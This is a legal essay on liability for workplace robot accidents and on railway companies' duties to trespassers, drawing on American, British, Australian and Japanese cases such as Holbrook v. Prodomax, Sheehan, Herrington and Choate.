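CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot* reports that Michigan regulators proposed a $7,000 fine for Ventra Ionia. State inspectors said a lockout device could have halted the machine. The worker's husband, William Holbrook, did not sue the company. Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker* explains that a Michigan employer is generally not liable for negligently causing an employee's death, only for an intentional act.

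The reason is *workers' compensation*, insurance that pays for injuries at work without proof that anyone was careless. It covers medical care and part of the worker's lost wages, and pays benefits to the family if the worker dies. In exchange, the worker usually loses the right to sue the employer. Khoury presents this as a protection for Michigan's manufacturers, but other American states have similar rules.

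Workers' compensation is often a good bargain for a worker who made a mistake. Uddin lost 80 percent of his damages for carelessness, which doesn't normally reduce compensation benefits. But compensation schemes generally pay nothing for pain and suffering, and the benefits can be modest. In the Ohio records, claims that involved only medical care or a short absence cost $816 on average, while claims with eight or more days off work averaged $47,526. Six workers who could never work again accounted for about half of the total cost, at roughly $678,000 each. The only death claim cost $154,863.

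The workers' compensation bargain doesn't cover a machine's maker or integrator, so a worker can collect compensation and still sue either of them for the losses it leaves out. Frost and Uddin both sued their employers, but an American worker with the same injury would usually have to look for a defect in the machine, even if the employer's training or supervision was the more obvious failure. This result is strange for maintenance accidents, because the employer, not the maker, enforces lockout every day.

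### What happened to each defendant

William Holbrook sued in March 2017. According to Courthouse News, he described FANUC America, Nachi Robotic Systems and Lincoln Electric in his complaint as makers of the robots, and said that Prodomax Automation and Flex-N-Gate had helped with installation. An amended complaint raised the number of defendants to six, including FANUC's Japanese parent.

In August 2019, a robot maker left the case before the formal exchange of evidence began. Butler Snow's *It Wasn't Me* (2019) explains that one of the maker's engineers had inspected the site and found none of its robots near the accident. That maker was presumably Nachi or Lincoln Electric, since the two FANUC companies stayed in until June 2021, when the parties agreed to dismiss them. By September 2021 only Flex-N-Gate and Prodomax remained. Flex-N-Gate, an affiliate of Holbrook's employer, had ordered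 the line, and Prodomax, the integrator, had designed and built it.

The main dispute was whether the software that shut down one zone at a time was a product. The companies argued that it was, and William Holbrook's lawyers disagreed. These positions are the reverse of what one might expect because Michigan caps damages in product liability cases, and the family hoped to avoid the cap with an ordinary negligence claim.

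Jarbou ruled for the companies. Michigan's statute defines any component of a product as a product, and the robots would not have worked as a line without the program. She added that the programming was in any case part of the line's design, so a complaint about it was a product claim. The negligence claim therefore failed, and the cap applied unless the family could prove gross negligence. Flex-N-Gate left the case because both sides agreed it was neither a manufacturer nor a seller.

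Treating software as a product helps injured people under the European directive, but in this case it limited what a bereaved family could recover. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) describes the decision as a possible outlier, since most courts had found that software was not a product. The decision is also weak authority for software sold on its own, because this program was part of a physical assembly line.

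Prodomax then argued that Holbrook's climb over the wall defeated the remaining product claims. Under Michigan's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961*, a maker is liable for harm caused by misuse only if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. The family accepted that climbing the wall was misuse. But Prodomax's engineering manager had testified that the walls, even when lowered, were meant to stop people crossing between zones. In zone 150, the wall rose only 37 inches above a platform in front of it. Jarbou concluded that Prodomax had foreseen exactly what Holbrook did.

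A barrier can therefore be evidence against its maker. In an earlier Michigan case about a worker injured in a press, *Steven Iliades v. Dieffenbacher North America Inc*, a judge who thought the worker had misused the machine still agreed that some reaching into it was foreseeable, "which is why the light curtain was installed". Leaving out the wall would not have protected Prodomax from liability, though, because the test also covers misuse that a maker should have known about. The family would also have had a stronger argument that the design was defective.

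The ruling did not establish that the line was defective. Prodomax had argued that no design can stop a user determined to evade the safeguards, and Jarbou said that this might be true but was relevant to a different defence. Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, a list of news about the case, has no entry after September 2021 and reports no verdict for or against Prodomax. The case may have settled privately or ended in some other way.

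### Payne and the full-speed test

Robot makers have had better results elsewhere. Michael Payne operated a robot cell at an aluminium wheel factory in Fayetteville, Arkansas. On 27 September 1994, he told his co-workers to take a break and stayed in the cell. One of them came back and found him pinned between the robot's gripper and a wheel inside a drilling machine. Payne died two days later, and his estate sued the robot's maker, ABB.

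According to an accident report, Payne entered the cell before locking it out and ran the robot at 100 percent of test speed, although the factory's rules limited it to 25 percent. The report attributed the accident mainly to his inattention, but ABB staff helped write it, which is a reason for some caution. OSHA inspectors cited the employer for removing safety devices from the cell, then dropped the citation when the employer agreed to correct the violations.

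ABB won without a trial in *Payne v. ABB Flexible Automation, Inc.* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, 1997). It had admitted that the robot did not meet the industry standard's definition of slow speed, but the court held this irrelevant because the only evidence was that Payne had been running the robot at full speed. Bypassing the safeguards did not in itself bar the claim, but it broke the causal link between the robot's admitted shortcoming and Payne's death.

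ABB had also admitted that the robot had no device to detect a person entering its reach. The estate lost on this point for lack of proof, because it relied entirely on ABB's admissions. It offered no expert opinion that the robot was defective without such a device, and no evidence that the missing device had caused the death. The Holbrook family, by contrast, had sworn testimony from Prodomax's engineering manager about what the wall was for.

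Other claims against suppliers fail for reasons unrelated to the worker's conduct. In the New York Appellate Division's *Jones v. W+M Automation, Inc* (2006), a worker at a General Motors plant lost his claim against the company that had designed and made a loading system to General Motors' specifications. Colloton (2025), writing for the Eighth Circuit, upheld a judgment for the installer of equipment that had killed a worker at an Arkansas packaging factory, because the state's time limit for claims over construction and design work had run out. If the worker's employer is also immune, the family may receive only the compensation payment.

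## Railway law: the right to a clear track

Nineteenth-century American courts treated a railway line as ground that the company had a right to keep to itself. Anyone who walked along it infringed that right, and the company usually owed them nothing if a train hit them. Factory cases were mostly about what the employer had done to keep people away from the machine, but in railway cases the walker was responsible for staying off the line, which often had no fence.

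### A brakeman on the wrong track

Patrick Mulherrin was a brakeman for the Lackawanna and Bloomsburg railroad in Pennsylvania. On 29 June 1871, near Scranton, he got off his train to turn a switch. He stayed to talk with the watchman, lit his pipe and set off along the northern of two tracks to rejoin his train. Another train was passing on the southern track. If he had waited a few moments for it to pass, he could have crossed both tracks and walked safely on the far side. A train from another company, the Delaware, Lackawanna and Western, which had an agreement to use the line, came up behind him and badly injured him.

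Mulherrin won at trial and lost on appeal. In *Mulherrin v. Delaware, Lackawanna & Western Railroad* (1876), Justice Paxson of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania wrote that a man who steps onto a railroad track anywhere except at a crossing "does so at his peril". The company's right to the track was "exclusive at all times and for all purposes". Once Mulherrin had finished with the switch, he was only walking from one place to another and had "no higher protection than a stranger".

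He would probably have lost even if the train had hit him at the switch. Under the law of the time, railroad employees whose work took them onto the track accepted the risk and could not sue their employer for a fellow employee's carelessness. A state act of 1868 put the same limit on people who worked around a railroad that did not employ them, and Paxson gave this as a second ground for rejecting the claim. Authorised entrants therefore had about as little legal protection as intruders.

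### No duty until the crew sees you

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave the fullest statement of the rule in *Sheehan v. St. Paul & D. Ry. Co.* in October 1896. On 30 October 1894, Sheehan was walking up the track to the village of Carlton, Minnesota, to buy tobacco and alcohol when his foot slipped into a cattle guard, an iron device set in the track to stop animals from walking along it. He could not pull his foot out or reach down far enough to untie his shoe.

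An engine pulling 16 empty flat cars was backing towards Sheehan at three to five miles per hour. He shouted and waved a big red handkerchief, but the engineer was watching a brakeman set the switches and the fireman was shovelling coal. Both said they noticed Sheehan only when he was three or four car lengths away. The engineer then reversed the engine, dropped sand on the rails and braked, but snow had made the track slippery, and the engine ran over Sheehan's foot and severed it.

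Judge Seaman, who wrote the opinion, said the company had "the right to a free track" and did not have to do anything in anticipation of trespassers. But it was liable for injuring a trespasser wantonly, and once the crew discovered that he was in danger, they had to make every reasonable effort to avoid hitting him. (Courts also came to treat children and people on habitually used paths differently.) The evidence showed that the crew had done what they could after noticing Sheehan, so the court upheld the directed verdict for the company. An earlier jury had found for Sheehan, but the judge in that trial had set its verdict aside.

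Sheehan probably lost his foot because the crew had no duty to keep a lookout. The line was practically straight, and at four miles per hour the engine needed almost a minute to cover the 315 feet from the nearest street to the cattle guard. Even the company's experts thought it could stop within 200 feet. If, as Sheehan said, he was already stuck when the engine reached the street, a crew that was looking ahead could have stopped in time.

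The rule also kept the condition of the equipment out of the case. Seaman said that until the crew discovered Sheehan, the state of the roadbed, cattle guard, locomotive and brakes did not matter, and neither did the train's speed. Sheehan therefore could not argue about the guard that had trapped his foot, whereas Frost won his case by pointing to the exposed part of a grinding wheel.

The California Supreme Court's *Toomey v. S. Pac. R.R.* (1890) took this further. A train killed Henry Toomey's 18-year-old son, who was walking along the track at night. The engine was running backwards, with no headlight or cowcatcher in front. The crew had not rung the bell or blown the whistle at a crossing about 150 yards away, although a statute required one or the other. The court held that a trespasser could not complain about the train's equipment, any more than a tramp stealing a ride could complain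 about the choice of wheels.

The court said explicitly that it was not relying on the young man's own negligence. It held that the company had no duty to him to do any of the things it had left undone. This distinction matters more under comparative fault, which let Uddin recover something despite his climb after the pigeon. If the company owed no duty, it was not at fault, so there is no blame to divide.

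The statute about bells and whistles did not help Toomey either, because the court read it as protecting only people who used the crossing, and Toomey's son was not one of them. The court gave the example of a train-wrecker who relies on the whistle to know when to escape and is run over because nobody blew it. He could hardly claim that the law required the whistle for his benefit. The example is a little unfair to an 18-year-old walking to the next town, but courts also interpreted the Factories Act by asking which class of people it protected, and Uddin belonged to that class.

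Some courts did not go as far as Seaman, who acknowledged that a few seemed to require the same vigilance everywhere on the line. In *Campbell v. Kansas City, Fort Scott & Memphis R.R.* (1895), the Supreme Court of Kansas said that an engineer must keep a reasonable lookout for trespassers but still made the company liable only for wilful or wanton injury.

### The crossing 315 feet away

Sheehan was injured on a track that crossed North Fourth Street. If the accident had happened at the crossing, the main issue would have been the crew's failure to look ahead, because the company owed the public what Seaman called "constant and strict care" there. The crossing was a shared space, but a person who walked a few steps along the rails entered an excluded zone, and no barrier marked the change.

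A railroad that owed strict care was not automatically liable for an injury. In *Gerety v. Philadelphia, Wilmington & Baltimore Railroad*, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in the same year as Mulherrin's case, a man had walked his horses slowly up to the railroad, watching them and not looking either way for a train. The court called this gross carelessness or recklessness.

Paxson and Seaman gave different reasons for the special treatment of crossings. Paxson relied on the public's right of way there. Seaman said the company had to take care whether or not anyone had a legal right to pass, because the crossing put it on notice that people were likely to be there. The American workplace safety tribunal later used a similar test when it asked whether workers would predictably enter a machine's danger zone. Paxson's and Seaman's reasons lead to the same result at a public street,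 but to different results where people regularly walk without permission.

### Testing the reasons

One reason for the rule was speed. *Toomey* repeats a judge's 1852 description of a railway company as having bought exclusive possession of its land and a licence to travel at "the highest attainable rate of speed". A fast train can't stop for everybody, and the California judges pointed out that a duty to warn trespassers would require trains to sound signals along the entire route. But the court applied the same rule to Sheehan's train, which was moving at about walking pace in a village.

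Campbell's case also poses a problem for this argument. He was 65 and was walking between the rails with his head down when a passenger train came up behind him. The engineer whistled repeatedly and slowed, and the engine came to a full stop just as it ran him over. The majority accepted that the train could have stopped at least 100 feet short of him. Justice Allen, who disagreed, thought that "the slight inconvenience" of stopping a train should carry no weight against a human life.

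Judges also relied heavily on passengers' safety. Paxson objected to putting hundreds of lives in danger for "a single foolhardy man". Again, Sheehan's train had no passengers. The argument is also weaker than Paxson thought, because a lookout would protect passengers as well as trespassers. In *Shoemaker v. Kingsbury* (1871), the US Supreme Court said that companies that carried passengers had to do everything practical to keep straying cattle off the line, and an engineer who is watching for cattle will also see people.

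Today most of the people killed are the trespassers themselves. The National Safety Council's *Railroad Deaths and Injuries* counts 954 railroad deaths in the United States in 2024, including 663 trespassers, eight employees on duty and two train passengers. Another 27 percent of the deaths happened at road crossings. Passenger deaths may be rare partly because the tracks are usually clear, but a person on foot is surely also less dangerous to a train than a cow is.

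Seaman also wrote that someone who chooses to go onto the track for his own purposes assumes the risks he finds there. This is persuasive for Campbell, who could have walked on a public road a few feet away, but much less so where a railway line has cut a town in two.

*Matze v. New York Central & Hudson River Railroad* is close to that situation. Matze, a mechanic, was walking home from work one evening in Albany. He went down some steps to the railroad and walked beside the track until the sidewalk became bad, then continued on the track. He was crossing at a place where people habitually walked when an engine knocked him down and cut off his leg. The city was planning a street there. It had paid every landowner on the route except the railroad, and workmen were already grading the ground.

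Judge Miller held that Matze had no right to be on the tracks and should have lost at trial. Companies did not have to look out for trespassers, "whether the population be large or small". This rule is simple to apply, but a town resident who lives on one side of the line and works on the other must choose every day between a detour and the risk of crossing the tracks, and the company created that choice by building the line there.

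Fencing law did little for such a resident. An Illinois statute of 1874 required railroads to fence their lines against livestock, but not within cities, incorporated towns and villages, according to the Illinois Supreme Court's *Cairo & St. Louis Railroad v. Peoples* (1879). There are practical reasons to leave town streets open, but this meant the law required no fence where most people lived, and under a rule like Miller's it would not have required a lookout there either.

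A harsh rule may at least discourage people from walking on the tracks. Both Paxson and the California court noted that some other countries made this a crime and thought it a useful precaution. American law has since moved that way. Iowa DOT's *Rail trespassing* warns that stepping onto railroad property is illegal and can lead to a charge. People still do it in large numbers. Operation Lifesaver's *Trespassing Casualties by State* (2026), which uses preliminary federal data, reports 789 trespasser deaths and 526 injuries in 2025, with 151 of the deaths in California. (The 2024 total above comes from a different compilation, so the two figures don't establish an increase.) More than two deaths a day suggests that prohibition alone is a weak deterrent, though these numbers don't show how many more people would walk on the tracks if the law were gentler.

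The last reason was property. Campbell's judges said the track between crossings "belongs exclusively" to the company. Mulherrin's case fits this reason poorly, because his own employer owned the track, not the company that hit him. The court said the line was the defendant's "for the purpose of moving their trains", which was enough to defeat his claim under the 1868 act. Railways also had a public character that ordinary private land lacks. A Pennsylvania act of 1831, which appears in an 1860 case before the state's Supreme Court, declared one railroad a "public highway" for carrying passengers and goods.

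Ownership of the track doesn't settle whether the crew must keep a lookout. Toomey's lawyer cited an old maxim that people must use their property so as not to injure others. The court replied that this meant not injuring other people's *rights*, and that the maxim did not define those rights. The same objection applies to the company's exclusive right. It entitles the company to tell people to leave, but it is not by itself a reason why the crew need not look where the train is going.

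Seaman's point about notice seems to be the best defence of the rule. Watching every mile of track for people who are hardly ever there would be expensive. But this supports a narrower rule than the one the courts applied, since it doesn't excuse a company for failing to watch a place where it knows people cross every evening.

### Whose job is the fence?

The owner of a mule fared far better than Sheehan after a Missouri Pacific train killed the animal on an unfenced stretch of line in St. Louis on 1 August 1877. A state statute required railroads to build fences and cattle guards, and made them pay double for any animals killed because they hadn't. The mule was worth $135, so the owner received $270. In *Missouri Pacific Railway Co. v. Humes* (1885), the company argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the extra $135 took its property without due process of law. The Court disagreed, holding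 that the extra money was a punishment for failing to fence and that the state could let the animal's owner keep it.

The statute required the company to build fences, and the company paid double damages if it neglected to. Once the fences were up, it was liable for animals only if it harmed them negligently or wilfully.

This duty did not extend to people. The Missouri statute listed horses, cattle, mules and other animals. Minnesota had a similar law from 1876, which required fences along the line and cattle guards at wagon crossings. *Fleming v. St. Paul & Duluth Railroad Company* shows that this law applied to the company Sheehan later sued. Sheehan had caught his foot in the kind of device that the law required to protect livestock. The distinction can be defended on the ground that an adult, unlike livestock, understands what a railway is. That is a fair argument in Campbell's case,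 but it depends on the person being able to understand the danger and get out of the way.

An Australian court reached the opposite result in a case about a mare. Reginald Barton was a horse-trainer whose family land lay on both sides of the unfenced railway from Gundagai to Tumut in New South Wales. His mare followed two other horses onto the line as a train came out of a cutting up to 200 yards away, travelling at 30 to 40 miles per hour. The driver whistled. The other two horses cantered off, but the mare walked along the track, and the train killed her.

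A jury awarded Barton £45 after the trial judge told them that it was negligent to drive through unfenced grazing land without keeping a lookout. The state's Supreme Court upheld the award. Its chief justice reasoned that a railway that runs an unfenced line through pasture implicitly invites animals to cross.

The High Court of Australia rejected this in *The Transport Commissioners of New South Wales v. Barton* (1933). Railways in the state normally had to fence for the benefit of neighbouring landowners, but a special act of 1900 had exempted this line. Justice Dixon accepted that parliament must have known animals would wander onto the track, but it had left in place the ordinary rule that owners must keep their animals off other people's land. The mare was a trespasser, and the railway's only duty was not to harm her intentionally or recklessly.

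The judges agreed more on the principle than on the outcome. Two of the five thought a jury could well have found that the driver acted intentionally or recklessly. They would have let Barton keep his £45, because the commissioners mainly wanted a ruling on their liability. Dixon thought Barton should lose, since a driver could expect a horse to move at the sound of a whistle.

Missouri and New South Wales had different rules about who had to keep animals and trains apart. In the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Gorman v. Pac. R.R.* (1858), Judge Scott explained that a Missouri statute had abolished the rule that owners must confine their animals. The owner of a loose mule was therefore doing nothing wrong, so it made sense to require the railway to keep the mule out. In New South Wales, the owner had to keep the mare in. A missing fence therefore meant double payment for the owner in Missouri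 but almost no protection in New South Wales, and this difference was not visible from the track.

The same is true of the open gate at the freight yard. If the woman was responsible for keeping clear of the tractor, then on *Toomey*'s reasoning even a broken headlight on the tractor would not help her claim against the haulage company.

### A bill for the delay

A railway can use its right to a clear track to defeat an injured person's claim, and also to seek payment from an intruder for a loss it says the intruder caused.

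On 7 December 2007, a 91-year-old man with severe dementia left his home in Obu, Japan, while his 85-year-old wife dozed. Cleary recounts in *The Law of Liability in Contemporary in Japan to Third-Parties for Damages* that he somehow boarded a train without any money and got off at the next station. He went to the end of the platform, opened a gate in the fence and stepped down to urinate, and a train killed him. The Central Japan Railway Company then sued his family for 7.2 million yen, about $62,400. Kusumoto (久須本) writes in *認知症の人による不法行為についての家族の民法714条責任*, a study of the case, that the claimed loss included the cost of alternative transport and staff.

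The railway could not have recovered damages from the man even if he had lived. Article 713 of the Civil Code exempts people from liability if a mental disability prevents them from appreciating the consequences of their actions, according to the Library of Congress' *Japan* (2016). Article 714 instead holds liable anyone legally obligated to supervise them, unless that person fulfilled the obligation or could not have prevented the damage. The dispute was therefore about whether the man's wife or eldest son had such an obligation.

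The trial court ordered both the wife and the son to pay the full amount, a ruling that carers' and doctors' organisations strongly criticised. Japan Today's *Family of dementia patient killed by train win liability appeal* reports that the high court cleared the son, who lived in Yokohama, of liability and halved the award. The high court still held the wife liable. The family had installed a chime to warn her when her husband went out, but she had not switched on the sensor at the door he used.

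The Supreme Court rejected the whole claim on 1 March 2016. It held that marriage alone did not make the wife her husband's supervisor. A relative could take on that role in practice, depending on factors such as their own health, how closely they were related and how often they saw each other. The wife had paralysis in both legs and needed care herself, so she could not realistically have stopped him. Two justices thought the son did have a duty to supervise his father but had fulfilled it.

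The court barely discussed the railway's own precautions, although a man who could no longer recognise his children had opened its gate. In a factory case, that gate would have been the obvious place to start. The family had tried locking a gate at home to keep him in, but gave up because he shook it so violently that it became dangerous. Justice Kiuchi, in a separate opinion, warned that making supervisors pay would encourage them to restrict the lives of the people in their care. If the railway had won, families would have had a financial reason to lock relatives in, and the railway would have had less reason to improve its gate.

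The ruling left intact the railway's right to compensation for delays. Under Article 709, a person who intentionally or negligently infringes someone else's rights must pay for the damage, and Cleary notes that Japanese families quite commonly face liability for delays after a relative's suicide on the line. A carer in better health who lived with the patient and managed his daily life might still be liable under Article 714. Olano reports in *Japanese insurers to cover train delays caused by dementia patients* that two large Japanese insurers responded to the case by extending their personal liability policies to train delays caused by relatives with dementia.

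## Intruders who are expected or detected

The railway's right to a clear track rested on the presumption that nobody would break the law by walking there, so crews did not have to look out for trespassers. That presumption is hard to defend once the company knows that people do walk there, and from the 1870s courts began to limit the right according to what the company knew.

Under American law, landowners generally owe trespassers no duty of reasonable care, according to Henderson (2009). The exceptions cover children, people who constantly intrude on the same place, and people the landowner knows are there. These exceptions now appear in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that binds a court only if the court adopts it.

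### The turntable

A turntable is a revolving section of track for turning locomotives around. The Sioux City and Pacific Railroad had one in the open, about a quarter of a mile from its depot in a Nebraska hamlet of 100 to 150 people. It had no lock and its latch was broken. Henry Stout, who was six, went there with two boys of nine and ten. Two of the boys began to turn it, and as Henry tried to climb on, the moving rail crushed his foot against the fixed one.

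A jury awarded him $7,500, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award in *Railroad Company v. Stout* (1873). Justice Hunt thought the evidence of negligence was not strong, but that the jury could reasonably find that the company should have expected children to play there and that a lock or a mended latch would have cost very little.

One employee had seen boys on the turntable before and told them to stop. He wasn't in charge of the turntable and could do nothing about its latch, and he never mentioned the boys to anyone who was in charge. The Court still treated what employees had seen as evidence of what the company should have anticipated.

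The same court narrowed the exception in *United Zinc & Chemical Company v. Britt* (1922). Two brothers, aged eight and eleven, died after going into clear-looking water in the cellar of a demolished acid works in Kansas. The company knew the water was poisonous. Justice Holmes held that the company was not liable, because there was no evidence that the water had drawn the boys onto the land or that children usually went there. A highway ran within about 120 feet of the pool and paths crossed the site, but Holmes wrote that a road "is not an invitation to leave it elsewhere than at its end". Three justices dissented.

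Section 339 of the Restatement does not require the danger to have lured the child. The Illinois Supreme Court's *Choate v. Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. Co* (2012) sets out the equivalent Illinois test, under which a landowner owes a child reasonable care if:

1. the landowner knew or should have known that children habitually come onto the property;
2. there was a defective structure or dangerous condition there;
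3. it was likely to injure children because they are too young to appreciate the risk;
4. the cost and inconvenience of fixing it were slight compared with the risk.

Stout's claim fits this test comfortably. The brothers' claim would still have trouble with the first condition.

### Paths, and people in plain view

Adults gained a narrower exception. On a dark, wet evening in January 1883, a railway crew uncoupled the rear cars of a stock train and let them roll towards the depot at Burgin, Kentucky. According to the evidence for Ed Conley's estate, the leading car had no light and nobody was keeping a lookout. Conley had heard the engine go by with the front of the train, so he had reason to think the track was clear. The cars killed him as he crossed. (The company's witnesses said there was a light and that Conley should have noticed it.)

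In *Conley's Adm'r v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pac. Ry. Co.* (1889), Judge Bennett of the Kentucky Court of Appeals ordered a new trial. He repeated that crews ordinarily need not look out for trespassers, but said that they must look out and give warning where a train runs through a town and they have reason to know that people habitually cross the line, even if there is no legal crossing. Matze, who lost his leg on his way home through Albany, would have had a much better case under this rule.

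Section 334 of the Restatement states a similar rule. If an operator knows, or should know from facts it already has, that people constantly intrude on a limited area, it must carry on dangerous activities there with reasonable care for their safety. Arizona adopted the section in 1946, according to *Trespassers*, a text on that state's law. A standard New Mexico jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Duty to trespasser; activity of owner*, adds the condition that the owner has reason to believe the trespasser won't realise the risk. Under section 334, the woman who cut through the freight yard would want to show that dozens of other people used the same route, because the exception wouldn't help her if she was the first.

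Under Section 336, an operator that knows or has reason to know that a trespasser is on the land must use reasonable care in whatever it is doing. Missouri is among the states that apply this rule (*Humphrey v. Glenn*). Even the court that rejected Sheehan's claim required the crew to make every reasonable effort to avoid injuring him once they had seen him. Importantly, Section 336 extends the duty to operators who only have "reason to know", which in the Restatement means having information from which a reasonable person would infer the fact.

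The D.C. Court of Appeals used the same phrase for public transport in *Whiteru v. WMATA* (2025). A passenger who enters a non-public area generally becomes a trespasser, even by accident. But if the transport company knows or has reason to know the person is there and is injured, trapped or otherwise in danger, it must take ordinary care not to cause harm and must give reasonable help.

### The broken fence at Mitcham

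On 7 June 1965, a six-year-old boy named Herrington was playing with his two older brothers in Bunces Meadow, a public open space beside an electrified railway in south London. The chain-link fence along the railway was four feet high, but in one place it had come away from a post and sagged to about ten inches from the ground. People had been stepping over it there for weeks, probably months, as a short cut to the park on the other side, although there was a footbridge nearby. The boy wandered off and crossed the fence at that spot. One of his brothers found him unconscious beside the live rail with severe burns.

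The railway's own papers showed that in April a train guard had reported children on the line between Mitcham and Morden Road. The stationmaster's office passed the report on to a manager in a memorandum dated 17 April and asked the police to investigate. After the accident, staff found three places nearby where children could get through, and they repaired the fence the same day. The British Railways Board at first said that its engineer had found the fence in good order that morning, but it offered no evidence for this and called no witnesses at the trial.

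The Board relied on *Addie v Dumbreck*, a 1929 House of Lords decision. A four-year-old boy had sat on a wheel in a colliery's haulage system, and workers who didn't know he was there started the system and killed him. Although the company knew that children often played near the wheel, the Lords held that its only duty to a trespasser was not to injure him deliberately or with reckless disregard of his presence. Under that rule, the Board had done nothing wrong, since nobody knew the boy was on its line.

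All five judges in the House of Lords' *British Railways Board v. Herrington* (1972) found for the boy. They gave several reasons for leaving *Addie* behind:

- *Addie* imposed no duty to do anything before a trespasser arrived. Lord Pearson thought this plainly inadequate for a live rail next to a playground, where the useful precaution is one taken in advance.
- Judges had been avoiding the rule with a fiction. If an occupier put up with regular trespassing, they said it had given permission, and so the trespassers were not trespassers at all. Lord Diplock wanted to drop the pretence and ask directly what the occupier had known and done.
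- Conditions had changed. Lord Pearson pointed out that city children had less space to play and less supervision, while electricity, fast vehicles and heavy machinery had made trespassing more dangerous.

Lord Wilberforce was less willing to abandon the old rule, so he kept it as the general position and added a special duty for lethal, continuous dangers close to places where the public could go. He also thought the evidence about the fence was thin.

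The new duty of "common humanity" was less demanding than the reasonable care an occupier owes to visitors. Lord Reid said it varied with the occupier's knowledge, ability and resources, so a large railway had to do more than a poor farmer. Even a railway didn't have to build a fence that no boy could climb. Lord Pearson thought reasonable efforts to keep people out would normally be enough.

Until then, the railway's rights against the boy had begun at the fence. The Lords held that the railway owed it to him to repair the fence while he was still in the meadow. Lord Wilberforce thought the 1845 statutory duty to fence protected cattle but not children, as in Missouri and Minnesota. The Lords based their decision instead on what the railway knew.

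Lord Diplock gave the most careful account of what a company knows. It knows what its employees, "even the humblest", see and hear, whether or not they report it. The company must actually know the facts that make an intruder's presence and injury likely. It doesn't have to recognise the danger, because the court asks whether a reasonable person who knew those facts would have recognised it. Since railway workers regularly patrol the line, and the Board had chosen to call none of them as witnesses, Lord Diplock inferred that at least one had seen the gap.

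He also said that an occupier has no duty to inspect its land for signs of trespassers. Lord Reid, however, criticised the Board for not enforcing a proper system of inspection.

### The test since 1984

Parliament replaced the common-law rules for England and Wales with the *Occupiers' Liability Act 1984* (1984). Under section 1(3), an occupier owes a duty to someone who is not a visitor if three conditions hold:

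1. The occupier is aware of the danger or has reasonable grounds to believe that it exists.
2. The occupier knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that the person is near the danger or may come near it.
3. The occupier may reasonably be expected to offer some protection against the risk.

The occupier then owes a duty of reasonable care, and can sometimes meet it by warning people or discouraging them from taking the risk. The duty does not cover risks that the person willingly accepted. It also does not cover property, so the woman in the freight yard could claim for a broken leg but not a broken phone.

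She could easily meet the first condition, since a haulage company knows that its tractors can injure people. The third favours her too, because shutting a gate takes almost no effort. Most of the argument would be about the second. The natural reading of "has reasonable grounds" is that the company must already have the relevant information, which is close to Lord Diplock's view. The visiting driver who left the gate open doesn't work for the company, so his knowledge is not obviously the company's knowledge. If no employee passed the gate that evening, the only record that it was open may be on the tractor's camera.

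### A moving train and a twelve-year-old

In July 2003, 12-year-old Dominic Choate was standing with friends beside a railway line in Chicago Ridge, Illinois, when a freight train passed at about 10 miles per hour. He wanted to impress his girlfriend, so he tried three times to jump onto a ladder on the side of a boxcar, while the girls screamed at him to stop. On the third attempt he fell, and a wheel ran over his left foot. Surgeons amputated his leg below the knee.

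Only parts of the line had a fence, and someone had torn open a section on the far side so that people could walk through. The jury put Choate's damages at $6.5 million and reduced them to $3.9 million because he was 40 percent to blame. The Illinois Supreme Court overturned the award in 2012. Justice Freeman held that a moving train is an obvious danger to any child old enough to be out alone, so the railroads owed Choate no duty of reasonable care. He also reasoned that fencing every place where children trespass would cost too much, and that no fence would have stopped a boy who was showing off.

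The result is understandable on those facts, but Chief Justice Kilbride, who first joined the decision, changed his mind when Choate asked for a rehearing. He wrote that the railroad knew children were repeatedly trespassing and trying to board moving trains, and had tried to stop them. He could not see how the court could call harm to children unforeseeable. He also asked what would prevent courts from applying the rule to trucks and buses.

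*Choate* limits the importance of knowledge. In *Herrington*, knowing that a child might cross the fence was enough to require a repair. In Illinois, a railroad can know that children are climbing on its trains and still have no duty of reasonable care if the danger is obvious. The cases are easier to reconcile because a six-year-old cannot see that a rail is live and because the broken fence was easy to mend. But the Illinois rule has already spread to a different kind of accident. National Law Review's *Illinois Plaintiff's Verdict Taken Away* reports that, after *Choate*, the plaintiff lost a jury verdict in a case about a 79-year-old man struck by a train as he crossed the tracks at a station.

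Kilbride's question about trucks applies to the freight yard. An electric tractor that stands still and then reverses without warning is a much less obvious danger than rumbling boxcars, so a court could accept *Choate* and still find that the tractor's operator owed a child reasonable care.

### Arkansas changes its mind

In *St. L., I. M. & S. R. v. Monday* (1887), an Arkansas Supreme Court case, Monday had set out drunk at night to walk along a railway line. After daylight, he saw a train three or four hundred yards away and kept walking towards a road crossing, where he meant to step off. His foot stuck between the rail and a plank. He waved his hat and shouted, but the train came on and cut off part of his foot. The crew swore that they had been keeping a lookout and that the accident could not have happened as he described.

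A jury awarded him $1,500. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had let the jury decide whether the crew should have seen him sooner. The court measured the company's liability by what its employees did "after they became aware of his presence". Even after seeing a walker, a crew could assume he would step aside, unless it was obvious that he couldn't.

Arkansas crews did have to keep a vigilant lookout for cattle, which farmers could lawfully let roam, as they could in Missouri. The court gave Monday less protection than cattle because it thought people could take care of themselves.

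The legislature disagreed, and in 1891 it required crews to keep a constant lookout and made the railroad prove that they had done so. The court explained in *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Co. v. Leathers* (1896) that failing to keep a lookout now counted as negligence, but that a victim's own negligence still mattered. An act of 1911 made the railroad liable despite the victim's negligence if a lookout would have prevented the injury.

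The current version of the law, given in FindLaw's *Duty to keep constant lookout*, requires train crews to keep a lookout for all persons, "including licensees and trespassers". An injured person can recover damages only if they were less negligent than the crew, and the damages are reduced in proportion to their own negligence. Liability therefore no longer depends on when the crew saw Monday. In *Adler v. St. Louis Southwestern Railway Co* (1926), the court applied the duty to anyone whom the crew "discovered or should have discovered" in time.

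A lookout must also be effective. In May 1912, a railway crew in Fayetteville let two uncoupled cars roll across a busy street at three or four miles per hour. Another child ran into six-year-old Charles Champion and knocked him down in front of the cars, which killed him. The engineer and fireman couldn't see around a curve, and nobody was riding on the cars. One witness said that a man with a broomstick could have stopped them. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the boy's father in *St. Louis & San Francisco Railroad Company v. Champion* (1913). If the engineer and fireman could not keep an effective lookout, the company had to put other employees where they could.

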